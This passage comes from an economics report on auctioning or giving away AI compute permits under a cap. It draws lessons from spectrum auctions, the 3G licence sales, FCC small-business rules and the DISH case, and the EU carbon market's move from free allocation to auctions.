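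Capacity at a particular site is a different product from a general permit. Plan A, as quoted by Growiec and colleagues, would confine AI-enabled industry to special economic zones. If each zone had its own limit, perhaps because of electricity or the number of inspectors, a place in one zone couldn't substitute for a place in another, and neighbouring places might be worth more together. Allocating these places would call for a multi-round or combinatorial auction. Selling them separately from general permits would bring back the exposure problem, since a lab could win permits and have nowhere to use them. The simplest remedy is not to tie permits to a location unless safety or the power grid requires it.

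### The same spectrum at €20 and €650 a head

In 2000, six European countries auctioned very similar licences for third-generation (3G) mobile phones, but the results differed greatly (Klemperer 2001, *How (Not) to Run Auctions*; Klemperer 2002).

| Country | Date in 2000 | Contest | Revenue (€ per head) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | March–April | 13 bidders, 5 licences | 650 |
| Germany | July–August | 7 bidders, 4 to 6 licences | over 600 |
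| Italy | October | 6 bidders, 5 licences | 240 |
| Netherlands | July | 6 bidders, 5 licences | 170 |
| Austria | November | Format similar to Germany's | 100 |
| Switzerland | November–December | 4 bidders, 4 licences | 20 |

Britain first planned to sell four licences, the same as the number of existing mobile operators. Newcomers might have stayed away, because in an ascending auction a stronger firm can always top their last offer. So the designers prepared a hybrid in which prices would rise until five bidders remained, who would then make sealed bids for the four licences. This would have given newcomers a chance of winning. When a fifth licence became available, the government switched to an ordinary ascending auction. No firm could win more than one licence, so at least one newcomer was bound to win. Nine newcomers entered, and the sale raised €39 billion.

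The Dutch copied this auction with five licences and five existing operators. Strong foreign companies partnered with the operators instead of bidding against them, leaving one weak newcomer, Versatel. Versatel dropped out after an operator threatened to sue it for bidding, and the government raised less than €3 billion instead of the nearly €10 billion it had forecast. Switzerland let bidders merge, and their number fell from nine to four in the week before the sale. The four winners paid little more than a very low minimum price.

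Klemperer gives auction design much of the credit, which is unsurprising because he was the main auction theorist advising the British government. Timing mattered too, because investors became less enthusiastic about 3G during 2000. Klemperer allows for this, but thinks every auction that year should still have raised more than €300 per person. The Swiss and Dutch cases support him, since the number of serious bidders collapsed for reasons that were obvious beforehand.

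Revenue is an incomplete measure of an auction's success. Italy reserved the right to withdraw a licence if too few firms entered, which would have raised revenue but left the phone market with one fewer competitor. A compute authority would face a similar temptation, because it could raise the price of permits by issuing fewer. With only four or five serious buyers, its auction would resemble the Netherlands' more than Britain's.

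### Messages in the bids

Bidders can also collude without speaking to each other. In 1999 Germany sold ten blocks of mobile spectrum in a simultaneous ascending auction, where every new bid had to be at least 10 percent above the last. Mannesmann, one of the two serious bidders, opened with 18.18 million marks per megahertz on blocks 1 to 5 and 20 million on blocks 6 to 10. Raising 18.18 million by 10 percent gives almost exactly 20 million, and its rival T-Mobil took this as a proposal to split the spectrum at that price. T-Mobil bid 20 million on the first five blocks and did not bid on the others, and the auction ended after two rounds. A T-Mobil manager later denied any agreement but said the company had understood the first bid as an offer.

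MobilCom sent a cruder message during Germany's 3G auction a year later. It told a newspaper that Debitel, another bidder, could offer services over MobilCom's network if Debitel failed to win a licence. Klemperer reads this as an apparent invitation to collude.

American rules forbid applicants to discuss their bids, their strategies or how they might divide the market afterwards. For the 2026 spectrum auction, this ban ran from 11 February to 13 July. It would have applied more clearly to MobilCom's remark than to Mannesmann's opening bid, which was valid. Authorities can make it harder for bidders to signal through their bids by hiding their identities or making them choose from preset amounts. If the auction has a single round of sealed bids, rivals have no later round in which to reply.

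### What recent auctions have raised

The EU auctioned 589 million allowances for €43.2 billion in 2025, according to *EU carbon markets 2026* (2026), the annual report of the EU's securities regulator, ESMA. The 213 auctions drew 24 bidders on average. The average auction price was €73.43, and total revenue since the system began had reached €265.7 billion by the end of the year, according to *EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS)*, a profile by ICAP, a partnership of governments that run or plan carbon markets. The market price rose to €90 in January 2026 and fell to €64 in March, so companies that buy allowances every year face large swings in what they pay.

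Ten bidders bought almost 90 percent of the allowances. Only 23 percent of the allowances went to buyers that needed them for their own emissions. Banks, brokers and energy traders bought most of the rest, often for smaller companies that lack the expertise to bid or need allowances only occasionally. Concentration among bidders therefore doesn't mean that the final users are concentrated. The same concentration would be much more worrying in a compute auction where the labs bid for themselves.

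The latest American spectrum auction ended on 23 June 2026. The FCC's *Auction of Advanced Wireless Services (AWS-3) Licenses Closes* (2026) reports that seven bidders won 200 licences for $3.57 billion. Verizon spent $3.16 billion on 82 of them, according to Inside Towers' *Big 3 Are Big Winners in Auction 113*. Seventeen companies had qualified to bid, and the sale took 72 rounds. *AWS-3 Auction Concludes With Bids Totalling $3.5 billion* (Neenan, 2026) notes that it was the first in four years, because Congress had let the FCC's power to hold auctions lapse in 2023. Congress has since restored that power.

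The licences offered in the 2026 auction were left over from 2014, when bidders withdrew or defaulted on their bids, and the frequencies had sat unused ever since, according to the FCC (2026). Winners in 2026 had to put down 20 percent within about two weeks and pay the rest two weeks later. A winner that defaults owes a penalty of up to 20 percent of its bid, plus the shortfall if the licence later sells for less. Compute permits would need rules at least as strict, because leaving a permit idle for even two years wastes much of the useful life of the chips it could have covered.

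### Who gets the money

An auction turns most of the scarcity rent into public revenue, and how the government uses the money can matter as much as the auction itself.

The government could use the auction revenue to cut other taxes. Klemperer cites estimates that raising one more dollar in tax costs the economy between 17 and 56 cents, because taxes discourage useful activity. On those figures, using the $7.2 billion from the 120 permits to replace taxes would be worth a further $1.2 to $4 billion. The government would give up that gain if it instead spent the money on a new programme or paid it out equally to everyone.

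Governments often earmark auction revenue for purposes related to the market. EU countries must now spend their carbon revenue, or an equivalent sum, on climate and energy. They reported spending €16.4 billion in 2024, including 22 percent on public transport and 20 percent on energy supply and grids. Governments may use up to a quarter of their carbon revenue to compensate industries that use a lot of electricity for higher bills. In the United States, up to $3.3 billion of the 2026 spectrum revenue will repay borrowing for programmes that include removing Chinese equipment from phone networks. A compute authority could similarly use auction revenue to pay for inspectors or safety research.

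Plan A's Citizen's Dividend would go to everyone. Growiec and colleagues liken the scheme to a capital tax that funds a basic income, and they model its effect on inequality in a fully automated economy, where nearly all income comes from owning machines. If the state takes a share τ of that income and divides it equally, the variance of incomes, a measure of how far apart they are, falls to (1 − τ)² of its former level. Suppose one person earns $90,000 from capital and another earns $10,000. With a 40 percent tax, the state collects $40,000 and gives each of them $20,000, leaving them with $74,000 and $26,000. The gap shrinks from $80,000 to $48,000, and the variance falls to 36 percent of what it was.

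This result depends on how the state spends the revenue. If it spent the same money on AI subsidies, the effect on inequality would reverse. Growiec and colleagues also see a practical advantage over an ordinary capital tax, because firms must buy the permits before they build anything, which gives them less chance to hide or move their profits.

A government sets a tax rate directly, but the price of a permit depends on the cap, and loosening a tight cap may raise more money. In the running example, issuing 150 permits instead of 120 would lower the price to $50 million but raise revenue from $7.2 billion to $7.5 billion. A government that had promised voters a dividend would then have a reason to weaken a cap meant to keep them safe. The EU has already brought forward allowance sales to raise €20 billion between 2023 and 2026 for its programme to replace Russian fuel, leaving fewer allowances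 to sell later.

### Auctions of ordinary computing time

Compute auctions may also develop without a cap. In 2025 Auctionomics, a company that Milgrom co-founded, joined with the exchange builder OneChronos to create a market for commercial compute. *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* (Salmon, 2025) explains that an AI company usually has to call a supplier such as Amazon or CoreWeave for a price. In the planned combinatorial auctions, it could bid for uninterrupted time on Nvidia's newer B200 chips, while also offering slightly less for more hours on H100s. AI agents would turn plain-English instructions into such bids.

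Data-centre owners would be the sellers in this market and would keep the money. If prices rose, they could build more, and the organisers hope that clearer prices will attract investment. Under a compute cap, the state would instead sell a fixed number of permits, and buyers would still need chips and electricity to use them.

A permit market could work alongside the chip rental market. If a cap limits chip-hours, and users will pay $5 for an hour on a certain chip that costs $2 to supply, a permit for that hour should sell for about $3. With a busy rental market, the authority could estimate that figure before its first auction and use it to set a sensible minimum price.

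## Why rich firms and incumbents can win auctions, and what has been done about it

A firm may outbid its rivals for a permit because it will earn more from the compute, because it has more cash, or because it wants to keep the permit from a competitor. Only the first reason supports the claim that auctions allocate permits to the firms that will use them best. Nobody can tell from the winning price why the firm bid that much.

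### A good use but not enough money

So far, the four firms in the running example could afford every permit worth buying. Suppose instead that the entrant can raise only $550 million. The auction price then falls from $60 million to $55 million, and the incumbent lab buys 65 permits, the conglomerate 45 and the entrant 10. An eleventh permit would earn the entrant $69 million, while the last permit each big firm buys earns $55 million.

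The total value of the compute drops by $75 million, less than 1 percent. The entrant's profit rises from $190 million to $195 million because it pays less for each permit. The two big firms together gain $520 million, and the state loses $600 million. But the entrant ends up with half the compute it should have, which could matter a great deal to customers who would have benefited from a stronger competitor. Resale doesn't help, because the entrant has no more money after the auction than it had during it.

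Defenders of auctions reply that capital markets fund good bidders. The entrant's eleventh permit would cost $55 million and earn $69 million, and the chance to share in that 25 percent return should attract plenty of investors if they can tell that the entrant's plans are sound. But every borrower has a reason to exaggerate, and a lab can't show its next model to every bank it approaches, while a conglomerate with spare cash can buy permits without having to convince outside investors.

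Evidence from the AI industry partly supports the defenders. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) attributes AI companies' lack of profits mainly to research costs, so investors have been funding large losses in the hope of later gains. They have also funded heavy compute spending by Anthropic and OpenAI, neither of which had an older business to draw on. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as two Chinese labs, MiniMax and Zhipu, combined, and OpenAI spent more still.

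Two labs' success in raising money doesn't show that every good lab can, though. The comparison with the Chinese labs is hard to interpret because American export controls limit which chips they can buy, however much money they have. Much of the leading labs' money has also come from companies that sell them computing. Microsoft invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google invested in Anthropic. These cloud companies can pay for permits out of profits from software, shopping or search, so a lab could have to bid against its own investors. Investors can also lose enthusiasm quickly, as they did with 3G in 2000, while a company that pays from its own profits can keep bidding.

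### Paying to keep a rival out

Richard Gilbert and David Newbery explained in a 1982 article on patents why a monopolist may outbid an entrant. Suppose an incumbent earns 10 as a monopolist, but each firm would earn 4 if an entrant obtained the one permit on offer. The entrant will bid up to 4, while the incumbent will bid up to 6 because losing the auction would reduce its earnings from 10 to 4. The incumbent will bid this much even if it plans to leave the permit unused.

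More generally, the incumbent wins if M − D₁ > D₂, where M is its monopoly profit, D₁ is its profit after entry and D₂ is the entrant's profit. This condition holds when a monopoly earns more than two competitors would together, which is usually true because competition lowers prices. Customers would gain from those lower prices, but they don't take part in the auction.

The argument weakens when there are several incumbents. Suppose four incumbents earn 4 each, and a newcomer would reduce this to 3 each and earn 3 itself. Together the incumbents would lose 4, so they could afford to outbid the newcomer. But no single incumbent would pay more than 1 to keep the newcomer out, and each would prefer that another paid. The newcomer can therefore win for little more than 1 unless the incumbents share the cost of outbidding it.

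Australia's 2021 spectrum auction shows how hard it can be for two firms to share the cost of shutting out a third. Optus had much less low-frequency spectrum than its two rivals, Telstra and TPG. Myers (2023), in *Spectrum Auctions*, calculates that without limits on bidding, the rivals could have shut Optus out only by buying all 70 megahertz on sale. Both would have paid the same high price per megahertz, but Telstra, with 42 percent of customers, stood to gain more than TPG, with 17 percent. The rules would also have prevented them from discussing who should buy what.

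Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly"*, objected that their argument implicitly assumes patents can't be transferred later. If owners can sell patents, an entrant that is better at research than the incumbent always wins the race. This makes research more efficient but doesn't necessarily help customers. In the example with profits of 10 and 4, an entrant that won the permit could earn 4 by using it or up to 6 by selling it to the incumbent, and a sale would preserve the monopoly.

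Whether a leading firm can block its rivals also depends on luck. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) contrasts two kinds of model. If past research doesn't improve a firm's chance of making the next discovery, no firm can pull ahead, and they compete hard until one succeeds. If research has predictable results, as Gilbert and Newbery assumed, even a tiny lead lets a firm block its rival. An auction is closer to the predictable case, because a high enough bid is certain to win.

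Excluding a rival becomes expensive when there are many permits. In the running example, the incumbent would have to push the price up to $79 million, where even the entrant's first permit makes no profit. It would need to buy 99 permits and would lose $891 million instead of making $1,770 million, so it would do this only if the entrant's absence were worth about $2.7 billion a year. The compute would earn $1.1 billion less in total, but an authority that judged the auction by revenue would miss this loss, because the state's revenue would rise from $7.2 billion to $9.5 billion.

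An entrant that is short of cash is much cheaper to exclude. Suppose the entrant has only $550 million and needs at least ten permits for a useful training run. At $55 million each, it can just afford them. By buying two extra permits, the incumbent can raise the price to $56 million, at which the entrant can afford only nine. This costs the incumbent about $70 million, which even a firm only modestly worried about competition might consider a bargain.

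Excluding a rival is also worth more when the rival has no other good way to compete. A phone company that lacks spectrum can build more towers. A lab that lacks compute can copy published methods or train its model on a stronger model's outputs. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that this could make the lab's compute go several times further, but doubts that it can close a tenfold gap in compute. The leading labs could also restrict access to their best models. Compute permits could therefore have a higher exclusion value than spectrum licences, at least for labs competing to build the most capable models.

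### The Justice Department's warning

In April 2013, while the FCC was planning a large sale of low-frequency spectrum, the US Department of Justice (2013) sent it advice that divided a licence's worth to a phone company into "use value" and "foreclosure value". Use value comes from using the spectrum, and foreclosure value comes from keeping it from competitors. The department argued that auctions usually work well when no bidder has market power, but that in a concentrated industry with high profit margins, a company might buy spectrum just for its foreclosure value.

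The department was most concerned about frequencies below one gigahertz, which travel further and penetrate buildings better. The two leading carriers, Verizon and AT&T, held 78 percent of this spectrum, while the other two national carriers, Sprint and T-Mobile, had almost none. The department expected new spectrum to do the most good if the leaders' challengers acquired it, unless there was compelling evidence that the leaders used their existing spectrum efficiently and still needed more.

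The department also acknowledged reasons to let big carriers buy more spectrum. Doubling a carrier's spectrum sometimes more than doubles its capacity, and adding frequencies to existing towers is often cheap. These advantages shrink as holdings grow, so the department wanted the FCC to weigh them against the danger to competition. It recommended setting the rules before the auction, since a company can't bid sensibly for one licence without knowing whether it may also buy another.

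The leading carriers objected strongly. AT&T's general counsel told the FCC that such rules would "rig" the auction, according to Next TV's *AT&T Accuses DOJ of Advising FCC to Rig Spectrum Auctions*. Technology Liberation Front's *DOJ Files Political Screed Asking FCC to Rig Spectrum Incentive Auction* (2013) complained that the department had presumed the leaders were inefficient without evidence. The critics had a point. The department showed that Verizon and AT&T had the motive and means to exclude rivals, but it documented no case of either doing so. Such evidence is hard to find, though, because a carrier can always say it is saving idle spectrum for future customers.

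A compute authority might get evidence more easily. If it metered chip-hours, it could at least see which permits went unused. An incumbent could hide its motive by running unimportant jobs, but it would have to pay for the chips and electricity.

### What the remedies would do for the entrant

Governments have mainly tried discounts for small bidders, reserved licences and limits on how much one company may own. The table applies each remedy to the running example when the entrant has only $550 million.

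| Rule | Incumbent lab | Conglomerate | Entrant | Connected applicant | State revenue ($ million) | Total value of compute ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 65 | 45 | 10 | 0 | 6,600 | 9,865 |
| 25 percent discount for the entrant | 64 | 43 | 13 | 0 | 6,538 | 9,903 |
| 20 permits reserved for the entrant | 60 | 40 | 20 | 0 | 6,550 | 9,940 |
| 20 permits reserved for both small firms | 60 | 40 | 15 | 5 | 6,700 | 9,815 |
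| Limit of 50 permits per firm | 50 | 50 | 15 | 5 | 4,200 | 9,715 |

The discount costs the state little. The entrant's extra demand raises the price to $56 million, so the big firms pay more while the entrant pays $42 million. Reserving 20 permits for the entrant works best, provided the authority charges no more than $27.5 million for each. But the authority would have to know that this firm had the best unmet use for them, and it holds auctions partly because it lacks that kind of information.

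If the authority opens the reserve to both small firms, the politically connected applicant qualifies along with the entrant and takes five permits for poor uses. Unrestricted resale would make this worse. Other permits sell for $60 million, so the connected applicant could outbid the entrant for the reserved ones and sell them to the incumbent at a profit.

The ownership limit performs poorly in the table because both big firms reach it, and the last 20 permits sell at a low price to firms with little money or little use for them. It performs better when the entrant has enough cash. The price is then $55 million, the incumbent, conglomerate and entrant buy 50, 45 and 25 permits, and the total value is just $75 million below the ideal. The limit also guards against an exclusion that would waste $1.1 billion, because 20 permits would remain for others even if the two big firms bought all they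 could.

### Limits on holdings

Spectrum auctions often limit the share of licences one company may control, a rule called a holding limit. Australia used one in 2021 to keep Optus competitive. Before the auction, Telstra had 60 megahertz of low-frequency spectrum, TPG had 50 and Optus had 20. A limit of about 80 megahertz in the main population areas let Telstra add at most 20 and TPG at most 30, which left at least 20 of the 70 megahertz on sale for other bidders.

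The responsible minister also reserved spectrum for Optus and TPG, against the competition authority's advice. TPG declined its share, but Optus accepted and paid about $50 million more than it would have for unreserved spectrum, because officials had fixed the price of the reserved spectrum at 25 percent above the starting price for the rest of the band. Myers considers this a regulatory failure because the holding limit already protected both companies and the minister had not compared the small remaining risk with the cost of intervening.

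A holding limit is attractive because the authority doesn't have to choose a winner or identify a deserving small firm. The authority must still decide how much one firm may hold, and Myers notes that no definitive number exists. In 2013, Britain's regulator, Ofcom, limited each firm to 42 percent of low-frequency spectrum. A 35 percent limit was also practical, but Ofcom preferred the less restrictive option.

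For compute, the limit on each firm's share of permits would depend on how much compute one frontier training run needs. If a run took 45 percent of all permits, a 40 percent limit would prevent any firm from doing one alone. That might suit a government that wants slower progress, but it should make that choice openly through the cap and the rules on training runs, not as a side effect of competition policy.

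### Licences reserved for smaller firms

In the sale that prompted the Justice Department's warning, the FCC bought frequencies from television stations and resold them to phone companies. It reserved part of the spectrum in each area for companies that didn't already hold much of the low-frequency spectrum there. The Justice Department supported the reserve, and some companies pressed for it to be at least 40 megahertz instead of 30.

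The expected fight with the two leaders did not happen in the 2016–2017 auction. Urgent Communications' *T-Mobile leads bidding in FCC's 600 MHz incentive auction* reports that T-Mobile bid almost $8 billion for 1,525 licences, the satellite-television company DISH Network bid $6.2 billion, and the cable company Comcast bid $1.72 billion. Verizon won nothing, and AT&T lost interest early. Sprint, which the policy was supposed to help, did not take part. By the time the reserve took effect, nearly every active bidder qualified for it.

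The FCC may not have needed the reserve, or the leaders may have stayed away because the reserve made it pointless to try to exclude T-Mobile. The auction results are consistent with both explanations. The reserve also made bidding more complicated, because the FCC had to run separate prices for reserved and unreserved licences. In some areas, a reserved licence ended up more expensive than an unreserved one.

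Reserving spectrum for newcomers has had mixed results in other countries. In France, the newcomer Free received reserved spectrum, undercut its rivals and won nearly 20 percent of the market. Austria reserved spectrum but attracted no newcomer. Economists criticised Canada's 2008 reserve before and after the sale. Portugal and Belgium gained new operators through reserves in 2021 and 2022, but Myers, writing in 2022, thought it too early to judge their effect on competition.

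In 2013 Ofcom wanted Britain to keep a fourth strong phone company, either H3G, the smallest existing operator, or a newcomer. It planned to reserve either a small amount of low-frequency spectrum or a larger amount of high-frequency spectrum, and used the auction bids to decide which. H3G bid £165 million more for the low-frequency option than for the high-frequency one. Its rivals' bids implied that losing the low-frequency option would cost them only £107 million more than losing the other, so H3G got the low frequencies.

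Ofcom also set a high minimum price, £225 million for H3G's option, to discourage companies that had no serious plan to compete. No newcomer was willing to pay the £480 million minimum for the larger package it would have needed. A similar minimum in a compute auction would keep out speculators, but it would also exclude a lab with good ideas and little cash, the kind of firm that reserving compute is supposed to help.

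### Payment by instalments

Government credit seems to address a shortage of cash more directly. In the running example, 20 permits would earn the entrant more than they cost, so it could pay for them all if the authority waited until the end of the year for payment.

The FCC tried instalments in 1996, when it reserved a block of mobile licences for smaller companies and let them pay over ten years. NextWave, a young company, won 63 licences with bids of about $4.7 billion. It couldn't raise the money and filed for bankruptcy in 1998. The FCC cancelled the licences and auctioned the frequencies again in 2001, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2003 that bankruptcy law did not allow it to cancel them for an unpaid debt. The frequencies stayed largely unused during the years of litigation over who owned them.

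Letting winning bidders pay over many years encourages reckless bids. A bidder keeps the gain if licences rise in value, but can go bankrupt and leave the government with much of the loss if they fall. The company with the most optimistic forecast, or the least to lose, may then outbid one that intends to pay. In the United States, the FCC now grants a licence only after it has received the full price.

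A compute authority could offer credit more safely by releasing permits month by month as the firm pays for them. If the firm stopped paying, the authority would sell the remaining permits to someone else. The firm would need enough cash for one month instead of a whole year, although it would still need chips.

### Discounts for a very large small business

After NextWave, the FCC relied more on bidding credits, which are discounts for companies with low revenue. In the spectrum auction that began in late 2014, a company with average annual revenue of $15 million or less could claim 25 percent off its winning bids. Bidders certified that they qualified, and the FCC checked the winners after the auction.

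Two new companies with almost no revenue, Northstar Wireless and SNR Wireless, won 43.5 percent of the licences with bids of $13.3 billion and claimed discounts worth $3.3 billion. DISH, which had average revenue of more than $13 billion a year, owned 85 percent of each company and financed about 98 percent of their bids, according to the appeals court's opinion in *Northstar Wireless, LLC and SNR Wireless LicenseCo, LLC v. Federal Communications Commission* (Millett, 2022).

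The contracts gave DISH far more control than its investment alone did. Neither company could pay an employee more than $200,000 a year without DISH's permission. After five years, each would have a single 30-day period in which to sell itself to DISH at a guaranteed profit. If it did not sell, it would face billions of dollars in debt within two years and have no realistic way to pay. The FCC concluded in 2015 that DISH controlled both companies and refused them the discounts. A court ordered the FCC to let the companies revise the contracts, but the FCC refused the discounts again in 2020, and the court upheld that decision in 2022.

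By then the discounts had influenced the auction. A critic quoted in RCR Wireless News' *Dish-backed firms lose $3.3 billion in bidding credits, FCC confirms* said the two companies used them to outbid genuine providers from Nebraska to Vermont. DISH's chairman, Charlie Ergen, called the decision a setback for an emerging competitor. Both may have been right, since DISH was far too big for a small-business discount but was also trying to challenge much larger phone companies.

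Northstar and SNR paid full price for some licences and defaulted on others, which the FCC auctioned again in June 2026. *AWS-3 Re-Auction Clears $2.9 Billion* (Neenan, 2026) reports that DISH had originally agreed to pay $3.4 billion for these 200 licences, and that its parent, EchoStar, would have owed the difference if they had sold for less than $2.9 billion. EchoStar entered the new auction, and analysts cited in Broadband Breakfast's *Verizon Accounts for 88 Percent of AWS-3 Auction Spending* (2026) think it was probably trying to push prices up. The sale raised enough, and the FCC (2026) confirmed in July that Northstar and SNR owed nothing more for their defaults, beyond the hundreds of millions of dollars in interim fees they had already paid.

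Eleven years after the FCC offered discounts to bring in small companies, the three biggest carriers, Verizon, T-Mobile and AT&T, won 194 of the 200 licences, including nearly all the disputed ones.

DISH did use other spectrum to build a national phone network. The FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026) reports that DISH spent more than $13 billion between 2020 and 2025 and that its wireless subsidiary went bankrupt on 30 June 2026. EchoStar had meanwhile agreed to sell spectrum to AT&T and SpaceX for $42.6 billion. Capacity's *FCC approves $40bn EchoStar spectrum sale to AT&T and SpaceX* (2026) describes this as the collapse of the attempt to create a fourth national operator. Inside Towers' *FCC OKs EchoStar Spectrum Sale, With Conditions* reports that the sale gives AT&T about 20 megahertz from the band auctioned in 2016 and 2017. AT&T thus obtained some of the spectrum that a challenger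 had bought in an auction designed to help challengers.

A compute authority would also have to decide whose money and permits to count. Many AI labs depend on a cloud company for funding and machines, though most are far more independent than Northstar was. If the authority ignored these ties, a cloud company could get around a holding limit by financing several labs. If it counted every lab's permits towards its backer's limit, cloud companies would have a reason to stop investing in labs, and some promising entrants would lose the money they need to bid.

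## Free allocation by past use or by benchmark

If an authority gives permits away, a lab with little cash can get its share without outbidding anyone, but the authority needs a rule for dividing the permits. Governments that gave away carbon allowances mostly based each firm's share on its past emissions or its output, and both rules favour firms that are already large.

### The two formulas

Under grandfathering, a firm receives a fixed fraction of its past use:

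A = γ × H.

Here A is the free allocation, H is the firm's use during a baseline period, and γ is a number below 1 that applies to every firm. Under benchmarking, the allocation depends on how much the firm produces:

A = O × B × C.

O is output, such as tonnes of steel, and B is the benchmark, a standard number of allowances per tonne. C is what Bornstein and Bedi call an assistance factor, which officials can raise or lower for particular firms. The dirtier of two steelworks with the same output receives more allowances under grandfathering. Under benchmarking, both receive the same number, so the cleaner one has more left to sell.

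In the running example, suppose that last year the incumbent lab used its 90 units of compute to serve 120 billion answers, the conglomerate used its 90 to serve 80 billion, and the entrant used its 20 to serve 40 billion. The entrant is the most efficient, using 0.5 units per billion answers, so the authority sets the benchmark at that rate.

| Firm | Past compute | Permits by grandfathering (γ = 0.6) | Output (billion answers) | Permits by benchmark (B = 0.5) |
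|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent lab | 90 | 54 | 120 | 60 |
| Rich conglomerate | 90 | 54 | 80 | 40 |
| Entrant | 20 | 12 | 40 | 20 |
| Connected applicant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 120 | 240 | 120 |

The benchmark produces the same 60, 40 and 20 as frictionless trading, but only because of the outputs chosen for the example. Output measures how much a firm sells, which is an imperfect guide to what it would earn from more compute.

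Claims based on benchmarks also may not add up to the cap. If every firm's output grew by a quarter, the same benchmark would entitle them to 150 permits when only 120 exist. The EU handles this with a uniform correction factor. When claims exceed the amount set aside for free allocation, officials divide that amount by the total claims and multiply every firm's claim by the result. In this example, the factor is 120/150, or 0.8. The EU's factor had dropped to about 0.78 by 2020, so even a plant that exactly met its benchmark had to buy more than a fifth of its allowances.

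### Charging customers for a free allowance

As with any tradable permit, using a free carbon allowance means giving up the chance to sell it, and power companies charge their customers for that lost income.

Suppose a gas plant is the most expensive plant needed to meet demand, so its costs set the market price of electricity. Each megawatt-hour costs its owner €60 in fuel and upkeep and produces 0.4 tonnes of emissions. If an allowance for one tonne costs €80, close to the €79.11 that S&P Global reported for 17 July 2026, each megawatt-hour uses up allowances that the owner could have sold for €32. The owner therefore won't run the plant for less than €92 per megawatt-hour, and every other plant can charge €92 too.

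| Profit per megawatt-hour (€) | Before the carbon market | Owner buys allowances | Owner gets them free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas plant: costs €60, emits 0.4 tonnes | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| Coal plant: costs €25, emits 0.8 tonnes | 35 | 3 | 67 |
| Nuclear plant: costs €20, emits nothing | 40 | 72 | 72 |

Customers pay €92 whether the companies bought their allowances or not. With free allowances, the owners keep the extra money as windfall profit. The gas plant's owner would have lost nothing by buying allowances. The coal plant's owner would have lost €32 per megawatt-hour, so free allowances for half the plant's emissions would have fully compensated the owner. Free allowances for all the plant's emissions nearly double its profit. The nuclear plant gains from the higher electricity price under either method.

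*CO2 Cost Pass-Through and Windfall Profits in the Power Sector* (Sijm, Neuhoff and Chen, 2006) estimated that power companies in Germany and the Netherlands passed on between 60 and 100 percent of carbon costs. At 60 percent, the electricity price in the example would rise by about €19, and the gas plant's owner would still gain all of it. The estimates assume that fuel and carbon costs explain all changes in 2005 power prices. Some of the 2005 increase may have had other causes, such as weak competition, but the finding fits the theory that companies charge for allowances they received free.

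An AI lab could do the same with compute permits. If it can sell a permit for $3, it has no reason to use that permit to serve a customer who pays only $1 more than the cost of chips and electricity.

### How the EU moved towards auctions

EU law required governments to give away at least 95 percent of allowances between 2005 and 2007. From 2008 to 2012 they gave away about 90 percent, and eight countries auctioned about 3 percent of the total, according to ICAP's *Compare ETS*. Power companies made windfall profits because their customers could rarely buy electricity from outside Europe, so the companies could raise prices without losing much business. These profits made free allocation hard to defend, and most power companies have had to buy their allowances since 2013.

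In 2013 the EU began using benchmarks to allocate free emission allowances to industry. The European Commission set 54 of them, based on the average emissions of the most efficient tenth of plants making each product. Industries that the EU thought likely to move abroad received 100 percent of the benchmark amount. Other industries received 80 percent in 2013 and 30 percent by 2020.

The EU lowers the benchmarks as technology improves, but within limits. For 2021 to 2025 it allowed reductions of up to 24 percent from the original values, and 31 of the 54 benchmarks fell by the full amount. In many industries, the best plants had probably improved faster than the rules let the benchmark fall. The EU has since raised the maximum reduction from 1.6 to 2.5 percent a year.

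Companies in the EU Emissions Trading System now buy about 57 percent of their allowances at auction and receive 43 percent free (Dwyer 2026, *Q&A*). The European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026) puts the value of free allowances since 2013 at about €255 billion, almost as much as the auctions raised. Companies were still receiving nearly half of the scarcity rent twenty years after the market began.

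The EU plans to replace free allowances in some industries with a carbon border adjustment mechanism (CBAM), a charge on imports based on the emissions from making them. It covers steel, cement, aluminium, fertilisers and hydrogen, among other products. Under current law, as importers begin to pay, European producers' free allowances fall to 97.5 percent of their benchmark amount in 2026, 51.5 percent in 2030, 14 percent in 2033 and zero from 2034.

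A cement works that makes a million tonnes a year and emits 0.8 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of cement needs 800,000 allowances. With a benchmark of 0.7 allowances per tonne, it receives 682,500 free in 2026 and buys the rest for about €9 million at the July price. In 2030, with the same benchmark and price, it would receive 360,500 free and spend about €35 million on the rest. Its owner therefore has a strong interest in delaying the schedule.

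The EU may well delay the end of free allocation. *EU countries back controversial ETS benchmark update after concessions* (Makuch, 2026) reports that governments approved updated benchmarks in June 2026 after the Commission promised industry more free allowances. EcoPolitic's *The European Commission has presented new benchmarks for CO₂ emissions* reports that free allowances could cover about 75 percent of companies' emissions under the benchmarks the Commission had proposed. On 17 July, the Commission proposed ending free allocation for the CBAM industries in 2038 instead of 2034. Other industries exposed to foreign competition could receive up to their full benchmark amount until 2038.

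The Commission attached conditions to this offer. From 2031, a company would have to invest the full value of its free allowances in cutting emissions within the EU. It would receive 80 percent of the allowances after submitting a plan and the other 20 percent after proving that it had carried it out. Makuch (2026) reported from a ministers' meeting in Dublin, in *EU countries clash over free carbon permits in ETS overhaul*, that these conditions had quickly become the main dispute among member countries. The business lobby BusinessEurope complained of bureaucracy. Greg Van Elsen of the environmental coalition CAN Europe objected to the extension itself, saying free permits "were never meant to become a permanent subsidy."

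Governments and the European Parliament moved faster on one part of the package. In November, they provisionally agreed on about 121 million free allowances for energy-intensive industries between 2026 and 2030, according to The Brussels Times' *EU strikes carbon deal giving energy-intensive sectors millions in free allowances* (2026). These would be worth about €9.6 billion at the July price. Days later, Euronews' *EU climate ambitions under threat as carbon market reform is softened* (2026) described a leaked compromise with further concessions on free allowances.

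Negotiators also reached a provisional deal on 1 December to strengthen the import charge, according to the Council of the EU's *Carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026). The wider review is unfinished. An analysis on Mondaq reports that the Irish presidency wants governments to agree on a negotiating position by mid-December. Under current law, free allocation in the CBAM industries still ends in 2034.

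### The case for giving permits away

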